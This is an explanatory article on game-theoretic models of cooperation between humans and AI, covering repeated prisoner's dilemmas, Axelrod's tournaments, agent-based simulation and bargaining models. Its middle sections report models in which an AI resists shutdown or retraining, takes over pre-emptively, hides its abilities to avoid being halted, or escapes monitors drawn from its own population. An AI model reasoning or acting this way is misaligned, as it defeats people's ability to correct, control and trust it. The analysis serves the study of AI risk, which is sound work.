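# Simulating cooperation and defection between humans and AI: how the models work, how they are tested, and what changes their answers

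## Repeated games and the reasons for simulating them

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's outcome depends on what the others do. One of its central problems is cooperation between parties who could each do better by defecting, which means taking the benefit of the other's effort and giving nothing back. Since the late 1970s, researchers have studied this problem partly by writing programs that represent the players, having them play each other repeatedly, and measuring how much cooperation persists.

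Some recent models simulate a hybrid population, in which some players represent people and others represent AI systems. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, argue that existing models of human behaviour cannot capture a society in which people and AI systems interact. AI systems can change their behaviour far faster than people can, and in several models and experiments a small share of artificial players, some following very simple fixed rules, changed how everyone else behaved. Models of hybrid populations work mostly like the older, all-human models, which start from a game with four numbers.

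### The example game

Two players each choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Defect | T = 5 | P = 1 |

The letters stand for the temptation to defect (T), the reward for mutual cooperation (R), the punishment for mutual defection (P) and the sucker's payoff (S). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. Many authors add a second condition, 2R > T + S. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) explains that without this condition, two players could earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating. In the example game, steady cooperation earns each player 3 a round, while taking turns earns an average of (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5. Both players have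 the same payoffs here, but a model of a person dealing with a powerful AI system may well give them different payoffs.

In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other player does. If the other player cooperates, defecting yields 5 and cooperating yields 3. If the other player defects, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation, and two players who each follow their own interest get 1 each when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

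Current AI systems behave much as this argument predicts. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, on four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. In the single-round versions, the models defected throughout, regardless of their size or whether they reasoned before answering.

### What repetition changes

Suppose now that the same two players meet for many rounds and remember what happened. If both know which round is the last, perfectly rational players still defect in every round. Szabó and Fáth give the standard argument, backward induction, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*. In the last round, there are no later rounds in which cooperation could be rewarded, so both defect. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier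 round, back to the first. In laboratory experiments, people do cooperate in games of known length, especially early on, which is one of several signs that perfect rationality describes them poorly.

Players cannot reason backward from the last round if they don't know which round will be last. The continuation probability, δ, is the chance that another round follows the current one. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1−δ), which is 2 for δ = 0.5 and 10 for δ = 0.9. δ can also express impatience. If a relationship ends with probability p after each round and money earns interest at rate r, Szabó and Fáth give the combined weight on the next round as δ = (1−p)/(1+r).

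Consider a player who cooperates until the partner first defects and then defects for ever. This strategy is grim trigger. Two such players cooperate in every round, and each expects

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1−δ).

A player who defects against grim trigger gets T once. From then on the partner defects, and the best reply to that is to defect as well, for P a round. The total is

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1−δ).

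Cooperation holds if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1−δ) gives R ≥ (1−δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

For the example game the threshold is (5−3)/(5−1) = 0.5. At δ = 0.9, steady cooperation is worth 30 and defecting at once is worth 5 + 9 = 14. At δ = 0.5, both are worth 6. At δ = 0.3, cooperation is worth about 4.3 and defection about 5.4, so cooperation is not sustained. Waiting a few rounds before defecting does not help, because the expected future payoffs after any stretch of cooperation are the same as at the start. The threat is also credible, because once both players have begun to defect, neither gains by stopping alone.

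### Why the equilibria leave the outcome open

Above the threshold, cooperation is an equilibrium, but so is universal defection. At any value of δ, a player who cooperates once with a partner who always defects earns 0 instead of 1 and does not change the partner's later moves. A family of results known as the folk theorem shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain many other patterns of play in equilibrium. Dal Bó and Fréchette quote the economist Jean Tirole, who called this multiplicity "an embarrassment of riches".

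Which equilibrium a population reaches depends on things outside the threshold formula. Take a large population at δ = 0.9 in which some players use grim trigger and the rest always defect, and pair them at random. The expected payoffs per match are these:

| | Partner uses grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 30 | 9 |
| Always defect | 14 | 10 |

If x is the share of grim-trigger players, they do better than the defectors when 30x + 9(1−x) > 14x + 10(1−x), that is, when x is above 1/17, or about 6 per cent. Cooperation is therefore the more successful strategy if the starting share is 10 per cent, but defection is if it is 3 per cent, and the rules of the game do not set the starting share. At δ = 0.6 the same calculation gives a threshold of one half, even though 0.6 is above the equilibrium threshold of 0.5.

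Experiments with people support this. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) reports an experiment in which 266 New York University students each played between 23 and 77 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with a new randomly drawn partner each time. The games used two continuation probabilities (0.5 and 0.75) and three values of R. As the students gained experience, cooperation fell to low levels in treatments where it could not be an equilibrium. Where it could be one, cooperation sometimes rose and sometimes stayed low. The paper also examines a stricter condition, that grim trigger is a better choice than always defecting when the partner is equally likely to do either. In the example game, this requires δ of at least 0.6. Cooperation rose on average in the treatments that met this condition, but it fell in several of those sessions.

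Their later survey of 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects in total, shows that learning has a large effect on cooperation. For one set of payoffs, the fitted model predicts that 62 per cent of people cooperate in the opening round of their first repeated game when δ is about 0.9, and 49 per cent when δ is about 0.1. By the fifteenth game, the figures are 81 and 20 per cent. The gap widens as people adapt, so a model that leaves out adaptation cannot reproduce this change.

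### Agent-based models, statistical simulations and institutions

An agent-based model is a program in which many separate players follow stated rules, so the collective result is computed rather than assumed. *An Introduction to ABED* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm, 2018), a guide to a free program for such work, lists what the modeller of an evolving population has to specify: how many agents there are, which game they play, when an agent gets a chance to revise its strategy, and how it then revises. An analysis of equilibria needs only the game and the players, and it gives a set of possible resting points. Specifying when and how agents revise lets the modeller also trace a path towards one of those points.

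Mathematicians can often describe that path with equations, but usually by treating the population as infinitely large. An agent-based model can have 40 players, players who differ from one another, or players who know only what happened to them last week. Its results are less general, however. Izquierdo and colleagues concede that any run covers only one choice of parameter values, and that seeing an outcome in a series of runs does not prove that it must always occur.

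A statistical simulation, commonly called a Monte Carlo simulation, draws repeated random samples from a model, often one estimated from data, to find the distribution of its outcomes. It doesn't need agents; one could draw cooperation rates directly from the fitted model in the survey. In practice, statistical and agent-based simulation usually go together. *Agent-Based Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, an open textbook, includes Monte Carlo simulation among its techniques for analysing finite populations. Running an agent-based model 1,000 times from different random seeds gives the frequency of each equilibrium, for instance cooperation in 700 runs and collapse in 300.

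An institution is a rule added to the game that changes who meets whom, what players know, what they may do or how many points they get. Suppose a contract obliges anyone who defects on a cooperator to give that cooperator 2.5 points. Both players then end up with 2.5, instead of 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator. Cooperating now earns 3 points rather than 2.5 if the other player cooperates, and 2.5 rather than 1 if the other defects, so it is the better move even in a single round. We can work this out by hand, without a simulation, provided everyone has signed the contract and someone enforces it.

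Simulation becomes useful when several institutions all work in theory. Tewolde and colleagues compare four: repetition, reputation systems, mediators to whom players can delegate their decisions, and contracts. They prove that under each one, rational players can reach in equilibrium any outcome of the original game that they all prefer to its equilibrium. But when the researchers had language models play under the four institutions, contracts and mediators produced far more cooperation than repetition or reputation systems, and cooperation based on repetition declined sharply once partners varied.

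### Axelrod's tournaments

The best-known simulations of the repeated prisoner's dilemma are also among the earliest. Robert Axelrod, a political scientist worried about the risk of nuclear war, invited game theorists to submit programs to play the game, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each of the 14 entries played 200-round matches against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. The simplest entry, Anatol Rapoport's tit for tat, won. It cooperates in the first round and then repeats the other player's last move.

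Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament, with 63 entries and match lengths that the entrants did not know. Tit for tat won again. He attributed its success to five properties: it was never the first to defect, it retaliated, it forgave, it did not try to outscore its partner, and it was easy to understand. He also ran an evolutionary version, in which programs with higher scores became more numerous in the next generation. This almost always ended with a population of cooperating programs, in which tit for tat was prominent.

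Tit for tat was the entry most likely to win Axelrod's second tournament, as it did, but a different random seed could easily have produced another winner. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports 25,000 reruns using the entries' surviving Fortran code. (The code of the first tournament is lost.) Tit for tat won about 63 per cent of the reruns. Otto Borufsen's program, a more elaborate relative of tit for tat that finished third in the original tournament, won about 31 per cent.

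The results depended more on which strategies competed than on the random seed. Entrants to the second tournament knew how well tit for tat had done in the first, many wrote programs that would cooperate with it, and three quarters of all moves in the reruns were cooperative. When Knight and colleagues made 1 per cent of moves go wrong at random, tit for tat lost its lead and finished behind Borufsen's program, which came tenth. Among 272 strategies, computer-trained ones took most of the top places, and the best of Axelrod's original entries came sixteenth. A team from Southampton University won an anniversary tournament in 2004, which drew 233 entries. According to *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020), the win had a mixed reception, and one objection was that the team's method broke the assumption that the two prisoners cannot communicate.

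### The parts of a simulation and one run

Axelrod's programs could not walk away from a bad partner, and no authority fined them. Models of human-AI cooperation often add such things. Their parts are these:

| Part | What the modeller decides | A simple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | What each combination of moves is worth to each side | 5, 3, 1, 0 for everyone |
| Players | How many, of which kinds, with which strategies | 10 grim trigger, 90 always defect |
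| Update rule | When and how players change strategy | Copy a player with a higher score |
| Exit | Whether a player may leave, and for what | No exit |
| Retaliation | How a player can make a defector worse off | Defect in later rounds |
| Institution | Which rules the modeller adds to the game | None |
| Outcome measure | What counts as the result | Share of cooperative moves |

A run is one complete execution from one random seed. In outline it goes like this:

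```
set the payoffs, δ, the institution and the starting strategies
set the random seed
for each generation:
    pair the players, as the institution allows
    for each pair, until the match ends:
        each player sees the permitted history and picks C or D
        pay both players, with any fines or transfers
        carry out any extra punishment and charge its cost
        end the match if a player exits
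        otherwise end it with probability 1 − δ
    record the share of cooperative moves
    some players change strategy by the update rule
report the recorded shares
```

With the simple choices in the table and δ = 0.9, the cooperative strategy starts at 10 per cent, above the threshold of 6 per cent, so it should grow on average. But if each player meets only one partner per generation, there is about a 61 per cent chance that no two of the ten grim-trigger players meet in the first generation. In that case, each of them loses the opening round to a defector, and there is no cooperative pair for anyone to copy. If everyone plays everyone instead, the grim-trigger players always meet each other. Izquierdo and colleagues point to a small but growing literature in which the choice between playing a few partners and playing all of them makes a striking difference to how the population behaves.

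## How payoffs represent power between humans and AI

Both players in the example game face the same four payoffs. A payoff table can also describe unequal players by giving each side different payoffs. A stronger side may gain more by attacking, lose less in a fight or do better alone. The main models of conflict between humans and AI differ in which of these advantages they include, and their conclusions about whether peace can last depend heavily on that choice.

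### Conflict as a prisoner's dilemma

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) model a contest between humans and misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals people do not want. They treat each side as a single player, much as models of war treat states. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. An attack is anything that stops the other side from pursuing its goals. Humans, for example, could shut down or retrain the AI. Both sides aim for a permanent result, since a partly defeated opponent could strike back. The table shows the payoff to the side that chooses the row.

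| | Other side attacks | Other side ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Ignore | 0 | 3,000 |

These are the payoffs of the example game multiplied by 1,000, so attacking is the better move whatever the other side does, and mutual attack is the only Nash equilibrium. Four assumptions produce this ordering: a successful attacker gains the resources the loser would have used, attacks destroy some of what can be won, attacking is better than being attacked, and two attacks destroy more than one does.

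The reasons for these assumptions are partly legal. An AI system is the property of the company that made it, and the company loses money whenever the system spends computing time on its own goals. The company may delete or retrain the system at will, and courts, police and probably governments would take the company's side if the system resisted. If an AI foresees this, it gains by acting first. Threatening it with punishment changes little, because it already expects the worst that people can do to it.

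Salib and Goldstein also point out that the company gets the benefit of a shutdown, while everyone who might come to its aid shares the risk of retaliation. A model that treats humans as a single player leaves this out. If a shutdown earns the company 2 and exposes everyone else to an expected loss of 3, the company goes ahead even though humans as a group are worse off.

The obvious legal remedy is to give AI systems a right not to be deleted. In the model, such a right moves some amount t from humans to an AI that obeys them. The AI obeys if t is above 1,000, its payoff from fighting. Humans prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone if 5,000 − t is above 3,000. A transfer of 1,500 meets both conditions. But if a successful attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer meets both, even though the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. In the example game's notation, the remedy works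 only if T > R + P. The authors also doubt that humans would keep the promise, since the transfer reduces their own payoff.

### From one contest to repeated trade

Their own proposal is to let AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But an ordinary court could enforce a small contract, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. Without enforcement, each such trade is a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Court-ordered damages make keeping the promise the better move, as in the earlier contract example, so each side earns 3.

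In each round, each side can now either trade, which earns 3 points, or attack, which earns 5,000 points and ends the game. After 1,667 rounds of trade, a player has earned 5,001 points, more than an attack at the start would have earned. Salib and Goldstein conclude that rational players would keep trading.

Their calculation leaves out discounting, which they expect only to raise the number of rounds required. That is true only if the players are extremely patient. With a continuation probability of δ, endless trade is worth 3/(1−δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At δ = 0.999 it is worth 3,000, so no number of rounds would be enough. The authors stress that their numbers are schematic, and the threshold would fall to 0.994 if each trade earned 30 points. But the argument still depends on how much trade is worth compared with a successful attack, and assuming a long future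 does not settle that.

Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium, because a player who offers to trade with an attacker gets 0, while one who fights back gets 1,000. Contract rights therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each player's best reply is to match the other's choice. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a player should choose peace only if the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. If it is worth 10,000, a chance of one in six is enough.

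Economic dependence can have the same effect without any change in the law, if a war would destroy things the winner needs. Suppose this lowers T in the example game from 5 to 2.5 for both sides. Each side now does best by staying peaceful if the other does, and should choose peace if it is more than two-thirds confident that the other will. Now suppose T falls only for humans, because they rely on AI to run their power grids and supply chains while the AI relies on them for little. The AI still does better by attacking, whatever humans do. Humans can work this out, so both sides attack, as before. Dependence creates a peaceful equilibrium in this game only if it is mutual.

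Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence between groups of people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. But a very capable AI might differ from people in ability far more than people differ from one another, so Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AI of moderate power, roughly human-level with wide margins on both sides. The most powerful systems, they write, "may simply not need anything from humans" and may face no risk in attacking, in which case trade would give them no reason to hold back.

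### An AI that expects a shutdown

The payoff for attacking may also depend on what the AI expects people to do. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, makes this explicit. An AI earns a reward r in every round it runs, and in every round there is a probability p that people shut it down for good. It can instead take over, which costs it C and that round's reward but removes the risk of shutdown. Writing δ for the weight the AI gives to the next round, the two choices are worth

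cooperating: r/(1−δ(1−p))

taking over: δr/(1−δ) − C.

With r = 1, δ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, cooperating is worth 50.25 and taking over 99 − C. The AI would therefore accept a cost of up to 48.75, or nearly 49 rounds of reward, to escape a 1 per cent risk. A less patient AI, with δ = 0.9, reacts strongly to changes in that risk:

| Chance of shutdown per round | Value of cooperating | Takeover pays if it costs less than |
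|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 9.17 | never pays, even at no cost |
| 10 per cent | 5.26 | 3.74 |
| 50 per cent | 1.82 | 7.18 |

Saklakov then lets people respond. They can trust the AI or shut it down pre-emptively, and the AI can cooperate or fight. If the AI gains more by taking over than by cooperating, people who know this will shut it down first, and no peaceful equilibrium exists. Otherwise, trust and cooperation can be an equilibrium. Saklakov holds the AI's incentive fixed at this stage, but notes that an AI expecting an attack would in effect face a higher p. In the table, at a takeover cost of 3, an AI that expects a 1 per cent risk cooperates and one that expects a 10 per cent risk fights. People who become more cautious because they fear a takeover could therefore make one worthwhile for the AI.

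Two of the model's assumptions may make conflict look more clear-cut than it is. The first is that every takeover succeeds. If failure meant shutdown, the patient AI in the first example would need a chance of success above 51 per cent, even if the attempt had no other downside. The second is that C is enormous for an aligned AI, so the result that aligned AIs never fight follows directly from how the model defines alignment.

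### Bargaining and the world before AI

The models so far compare peace with war, but *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) compares peace with the world before AI. It shows that a peaceful agreement both sides accept can still leave people worse off than they were before AI.

Humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. Humans get a share x and the AI gets the rest. The model has these main quantities:

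| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Independence, θ | Fraction of its full productivity that the AI keeps without human help |
| Human productivity, s | How productive resources are in human hands, with 1 as the level before AI |
| Sustaining share, x̄ | Smallest share that keeps human labour and institutions going |
| Capability, κ | What the AI produces for its own goal from each unit of resources |
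| Alignment, α | Weight the AI gives to the human payoff as against its own goal |
| Human cost of conflict | Fraction of their pre-AI payoff that humans lose if bargaining fails |
| AI's cost of conflict | Loss to the AI if bargaining fails, as a fraction of its full output |

The human payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the human share of resources. Before AI, humans had all the resources, so x and s were both 1 and the payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. With AI, humans get the same payoff when sx = 1, so they need a share of at least 1/s to be no worse off.

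Consider first an AI with no concern for people (α = 0). Alone it produces a fraction θ of its full output. If it gives up a share x, and that share is large enough to keep people working, it produces a fraction 1 − x. It gains from the deal only if x is below 1 − θ, and humans gain on their pre-AI position only if x is above 1/s. Both can gain only if

θ < 1 − max(x̄, 1/s).

If AI makes human-held resources five times as productive, humans need a share of 0.2. If x̄ is no larger than that, exchange can leave both sides better off only if θ is below 0.8. At θ = 0.5 the AI would concede up to half the resources, and at θ = 0.9 it would concede no more than a tenth. The condition depends on how much of the AI's output relies on people. The AI's capability does not affect it, because a more capable AI produces more in the same proportion with and without people.

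Meeting the condition makes a good deal possible, but whether people get it depends on their bargaining power. Mohseni uses the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the division that maximises the weighted product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement points, meaning what each would have if bargaining failed. Humans' disagreement point can be lower than what they had before AI, since they may lose land, energy or a war. Suppose failure would halve their pre-AI payoff, to 0.32, and x̄ is 0.05. An AI with almost all the bargaining power then offers them about 0.32, even if θ is zero and it can produce nothing without them.

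Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters. An exchange that benefited both sides was possible in 62.3 per cent of them, but bargaining with an AI that did not care about people produced one in only 36.8 per cent. These figures depend on the ranges chosen for the parameters and are not estimates of how likely each outcome is.

People have a second source of leverage if they can harm the AI in a conflict. When s is 5 and the AI is fully independent, the threatened loss has to exceed a fifth of the AI's potential output to deter it. If people can destroy only a fixed amount and the AI becomes ten times as productive, the threatened loss falls to a tenth of its former share of that output. An AI held back only by such a threat would be better off if people did not exist, so the relationship no longer benefits both sides.

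Once people have neither kind of leverage, only alignment keeps them above their old position. For a fully independent AI with s = 5, the lowest value of α that could suffice is 0.24 at κ = 1, 0.76 at κ = 10 and 0.97 at κ = 100. The steep rise depends on an assumption Mohseni calls insatiable goals, which is that a more capable AI values an extra unit of resources ever more highly relative to what people would gain from it. Without that assumption, no case in the parameter sweep needed an α of 0.9 or more. The exact values also depend on the units used to measure the two payoffs.

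### The advocates' replies

Supporters of trade between humans and AI answer that people will stay useful for longer than it seems. In the introduction to their law review article, Salib and Goldstein appeal to comparative advantage. Even an AI that is better than people at every task may benefit from leaving the less valuable ones to them, because its time is so valuable. Mohseni accepts that people would then add something to the AI's output, so θ stays below 1. When s = 5, however, they would have to add more than a fifth of that output. They would also need to avoid undercutting one another. If several groups can supply the same help, competition leaves each with only what it would get if bargaining failed.

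Growth gives the advocates a better argument. If AI made human-held resources 50 times as productive, people would need only 2 per cent of the total to match their old position, and exchange could work up to θ = 0.98, provided that such a small share sustained their work. Mohseni grants that growth reduces the share needed to satisfy people, but replies that an AI that is fully independent of people and doesn't care about them still loses something on every unit it leaves them. People also need a minimum amount of land, food and energy to live. Exchange therefore lasts only if s rises fast enough to offset the rise in θ, and the model assumes values for both.

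A powerful AI might also leave people alone. Mohseni attributes to Barnett the argument that an AI that doesn't need humans has less reason to harm them. If it takes nothing from them, they keep what they had before even when bargaining fails. But this requires an AI that does not want the same resources, because one that outbids people for land and energy makes them poorer even without violence.

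Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AI systems rights to hold property and make contracts would also make it possible to impose duties on them and fine them for fraud or violence, because they would have something to lose. They judge that the incentives for peace would outweigh the risk that AI systems use these rights to grow more powerful. Mohseni argues that such laws hold only while people have leverage. Once they lose it, someone has to enforce the laws against a stronger party, and if the enforcer is another AI, people depend on that AI's alignment.

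Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, object to the starting point because they think permanent control may itself provoke conflict. They would widen an AI's autonomy step by step and negotiate with it. One of their alternatives to Nash's approach is the Berge equilibrium, in which each player's move is the best one for the other player. Mutual cooperation is a Berge equilibrium of the example game, because cooperating always gives the other player more. But players who choose this way already care about each other's payoffs. In Mohseni's terms, they have a high α, which exchange was supposed to make unnecessary.

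### When power changes during the game

Most repeated games keep the same payoffs in every round. If the AI's payoff for mutual defection in the example game instead rises gradually from 1 to 2.8 as it learns to manage without people, and everything else stays the same, the threshold (T−R)/(T−P) rises from 0.5 to 0.91. At δ = 0.9, the threat of permanent defection keeps the AI cooperative only until the threshold passes 0.9. If both sides can foresee the round in which this happens, backward induction applies again and rules out cooperation from the start. Simulations with fixed payoffs would find that cooperation can last under the early payoffs but not under the late ones, and would miss that expecting the change can end cooperation in advance.

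A side that is stronger now but expects to be weaker later has a reason to attack while it can. Salib and Goldstein recognise this danger for rights that only transfer resources from one side to the other, but they argue that trade avoids it by making both sides richer. In Mohseni's model, the danger returns once the gains from trade shrink, because an AI that is gaining power cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms. People may then halt its development even though both sides would have been better off continuing on fixed terms.

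A fairly well aligned AI can make this worse. Mohseni gives an example with two periods, in which people decide after the first whether to let the AI become more capable. With no alignment, they halt and leave both sides worse off in 65 per cent of the possible later situations. With alignment at α = 0.8, this rises to 86 per cent, because the first agreement is already so good that people have more to lose by going on. Such halts disappear only once α passes about 0.995.

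People may also not know when to halt an AI. If they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and hiding abilities takes little effort and usually works, then every highly capable AI in the model hides its abilities, including the aligned ones. A simulation that shows both players the true payoffs in each round leaves out this problem.

Bargaining power can shift before independence does. Mohseni traces one path of rising capability, with s = 3, along which a mutually beneficial exchange remains possible until θ reaches two-thirds. But because the AI's bargaining power rises along this path, the actual agreement falls below the pre-AI baseline when θ is only about a third.

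The mix of AI variants may also change. If variants that keep more resources spread faster, those that leave nothing to people will displace those that leave a share of 0.2, unless the expected penalty for leaving nothing is at least 0.2. If the penalty is half a variant's resources, monitors would have to catch at least 40 per cent of offenders to prevent this. If the monitors are drawn from the AI population, detection weakens as offenders multiply, and beyond a certain share, offenders take over the whole population.

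### Cooperation rates and welfare

Simulations of repeated games usually report how often the players cooperate, which does not show whether people are better off. Subtracting 2 from every human payoff in the example game changes T, R, P and S to 3, 1, −1 and −2 but keeps the differences between them the same. Every best reply, every equilibrium and the threshold for δ therefore stay the same, as does the behavior of people who learn by comparing their scores with those of other people. The cooperation rate is identical, but each round of mutual cooperation is now worth 1 to the human player instead of 3. If people earned 2 a round before AI, mutual cooperation leaves them better off than before in the original game and worse off in the altered one.

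The bargaining model produces such losses without a change of scale. One example again uses s = 5, with x̄ = 0.05, an AI that does not care about people, and a failed bargain that halves people's pre-AI payoff of 0.63.

| Independence θ | Largest share the AI would concede | Human payoff at that share | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.92 | Agreement, and people can gain |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.63 | Agreement, and people at best break even |
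| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.39 | Agreement, and people lose |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.22 | No agreement, and people get 0.32 |

When θ is between 0.8 and about 0.92, both sides prefer the agreement to a breakdown, yet people end up worse off than before AI. A simulation that counted agreements would record complete cooperation throughout this range.

Whether an outcome counts as good for humans depends on the baseline it is compared with. Salib and Goldstein's table gives humans 3,000 in peace and 1,000 in war, but it does not show what they had before AI. If they had 4,000, peace would leave them worse off than before, though far better off than war would. Mohseni uses the pre-AI baseline to test the hope that AI will leave people better off, and does not claim that this baseline is the right standard in general. An agreement could pass this test and still fail a standard of fair division, for example by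 giving people slightly more than they had and the AI nearly everything else.

A single average payoff for humans can also hide differences between groups. In another of Mohseni's examples, 5 per cent of people control the computing the AI depends on. Even with no alignment, they remain better off than before AI until θ passes 0.92, whereas everyone else needs an α of 0.81 to do the same when θ is 0.5. The gap comes from assuming that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict, which a modeller might reasonably dispute. A simulation should therefore report each human group's payoff alongside the cooperation rate, and compare it with what that group had before AI and what it would have if cooperation broke down.

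## How the players are represented and how they adapt

A simulation needs a payoff table, which sets what each outcome is worth, and a rule for how each player chooses its moves. It usually also needs a rule for how those choices adapt over time. People and AI systems may differ in both rules. In most published models of hybrid populations, only the people adapt, and the results depend on whom they can copy.

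### Strategies with a short memory

The simplest players follow a fixed strategy, such as always cooperate, always defect or tit for tat. Another fixed strategy, win-stay lose-shift, repeats the player's last move if it earned 3 or 5 points and switches if it earned 0 or 1.

None of these players needs to remember more than the previous round, which has four possible outcomes. Their strategies are called memory-one strategies, and each consists of four probabilities, one for cooperating after each outcome. *Reactive learning strategies for iterated games* (2019) adds a fifth, the probability of cooperating in the opening round. In the table, each outcome lists the player's own move first.

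| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit for tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit for tat (forgives one time in three) | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Some simple strategies don't fit this format, such as one in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) that copies the partner's move from two rounds earlier. But one round of memory may be a fair description of how people play. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) cites experiments in which people had trouble remembering their partners' past moves, and others in which strategies that depend only on the last round described most people's play well.

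Small differences between these strategies matter a lot once players make mistakes. Suppose two players have been cooperating and one defects by accident. If both use tit for tat, they now take turns defecting until the next mistake. Over a very long game with rare mistakes, they spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes and average 2.25 points a round instead of 3. Two grim-trigger players end up defecting almost all the time. Two win-stay lose-shift players both defect in the next round, score poorly, and return to cooperation the round after. As Baek and colleagues point out, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift differ only in what they do after mutual defection.

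Win-stay lose-shift also has a weakness. It cooperates every other round with a player who always defects, so in the example game the defector earns 5 and 1 in alternate rounds. At δ = 0.9 this is worth 31.05, slightly more than the 30 that each of two win-stay lose-shift players earns against the other, so defectors can invade. If T were 4 instead of 5, the defector would get only 25.8. Baek and colleagues found a similar dependence on payoffs in their simulations. Win-stay lose-shift did best when cooperating meant giving up little payoff, while strategies that randomise could raise cooperation when it meant giving up a lot.

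### Players that learn during the game

A reinforcement learner starts without a settled strategy and forms one from the points it receives. In Q-learning, a standard method, the learner keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the long-run value of making move a in situation s, where s might be the outcome of the previous round. After each round it corrects the estimate for the move it has just made:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η[r + δ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)].

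Here r is the payoff, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is the higher of the learner's estimates for its two possible next moves. The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. Suppose that after mutual cooperation a learner values cooperating at 20 and defecting at 18. It defects, earns 5, and reaches a situation where it values the better move at 12. With δ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, its estimate for defecting falls to 18 + 0.1 × (5 + 10.8 − 18) = 17.78, because the 5 points did not make up for the worse situation that followed.

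A learner that always made the move with the higher estimate might never discover that the other move had become better. The Boltzmann choice rule avoids this by making the better-looking move more likely but not certain:

probability of cooperating = 1/(1 + exp(−(Q(s,C) − Q(s,D))/τ)).

The temperature τ sets how much the learner experiments. If its estimates are 20 for cooperation and 18 for defection, it cooperates with probability 0.88 at τ = 1 and 0.55 at τ = 10.

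At any moment, this learner is a memory-one player, but its four probabilities change as it learns. The mathematical guarantee that Q-learning eventually finds the best moves assumes a fixed environment, so it does not apply when two of these learners play each other, because each one's partner is also changing.

An LLM agent is a large language model that reads a description of the game and the moves so far, then replies with a move. It needs no table of probabilities or estimates. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, for example, such models play a prisoner's dilemma of known length with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0. The model usually does not change during a match, so it can adapt only through the growing record of play in the text it reads. The wording of the description and the length of the record are therefore part of the player, and changing either in effect changes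 its strategy.

### How strategies spread through a population

The update rules in most evolutionary models work on whole populations. Players keep a strategy for a time, and strategies that earn more become more common. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, describe the replicator equation as the standard model. If x is the share of players using a strategy, f is what that strategy earns and f̄ is the population average, then

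dx/dt = x(f − f̄).

Against always defect at δ = 0.9, tit for tat earns the same amounts as grim trigger did in the earlier example: 30 with its own kind and 9 with a defector, who gets 14 from it and 10 from another defector. If x is the share of tit-for-tat players, they earn 17x − 1 more than the defectors, and the replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1−x)(17x − 1).

Tit for tat spreads once it exceeds 1/17 of the population and dies out below that. The threshold falls as future rounds matter more, reaching 1/197 at δ = 0.99.

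The equation assumes an infinitely large population and ignores chance. The Moran process includes chance and keeps the number of players fixed. At each step, the model picks one player to reproduce, and the copy replaces a player chosen at random. Players with higher payoffs are more likely to be picked to reproduce. Modelers often make the probability of reproducing proportional to exp(β × payoff), where β is the selection strength.

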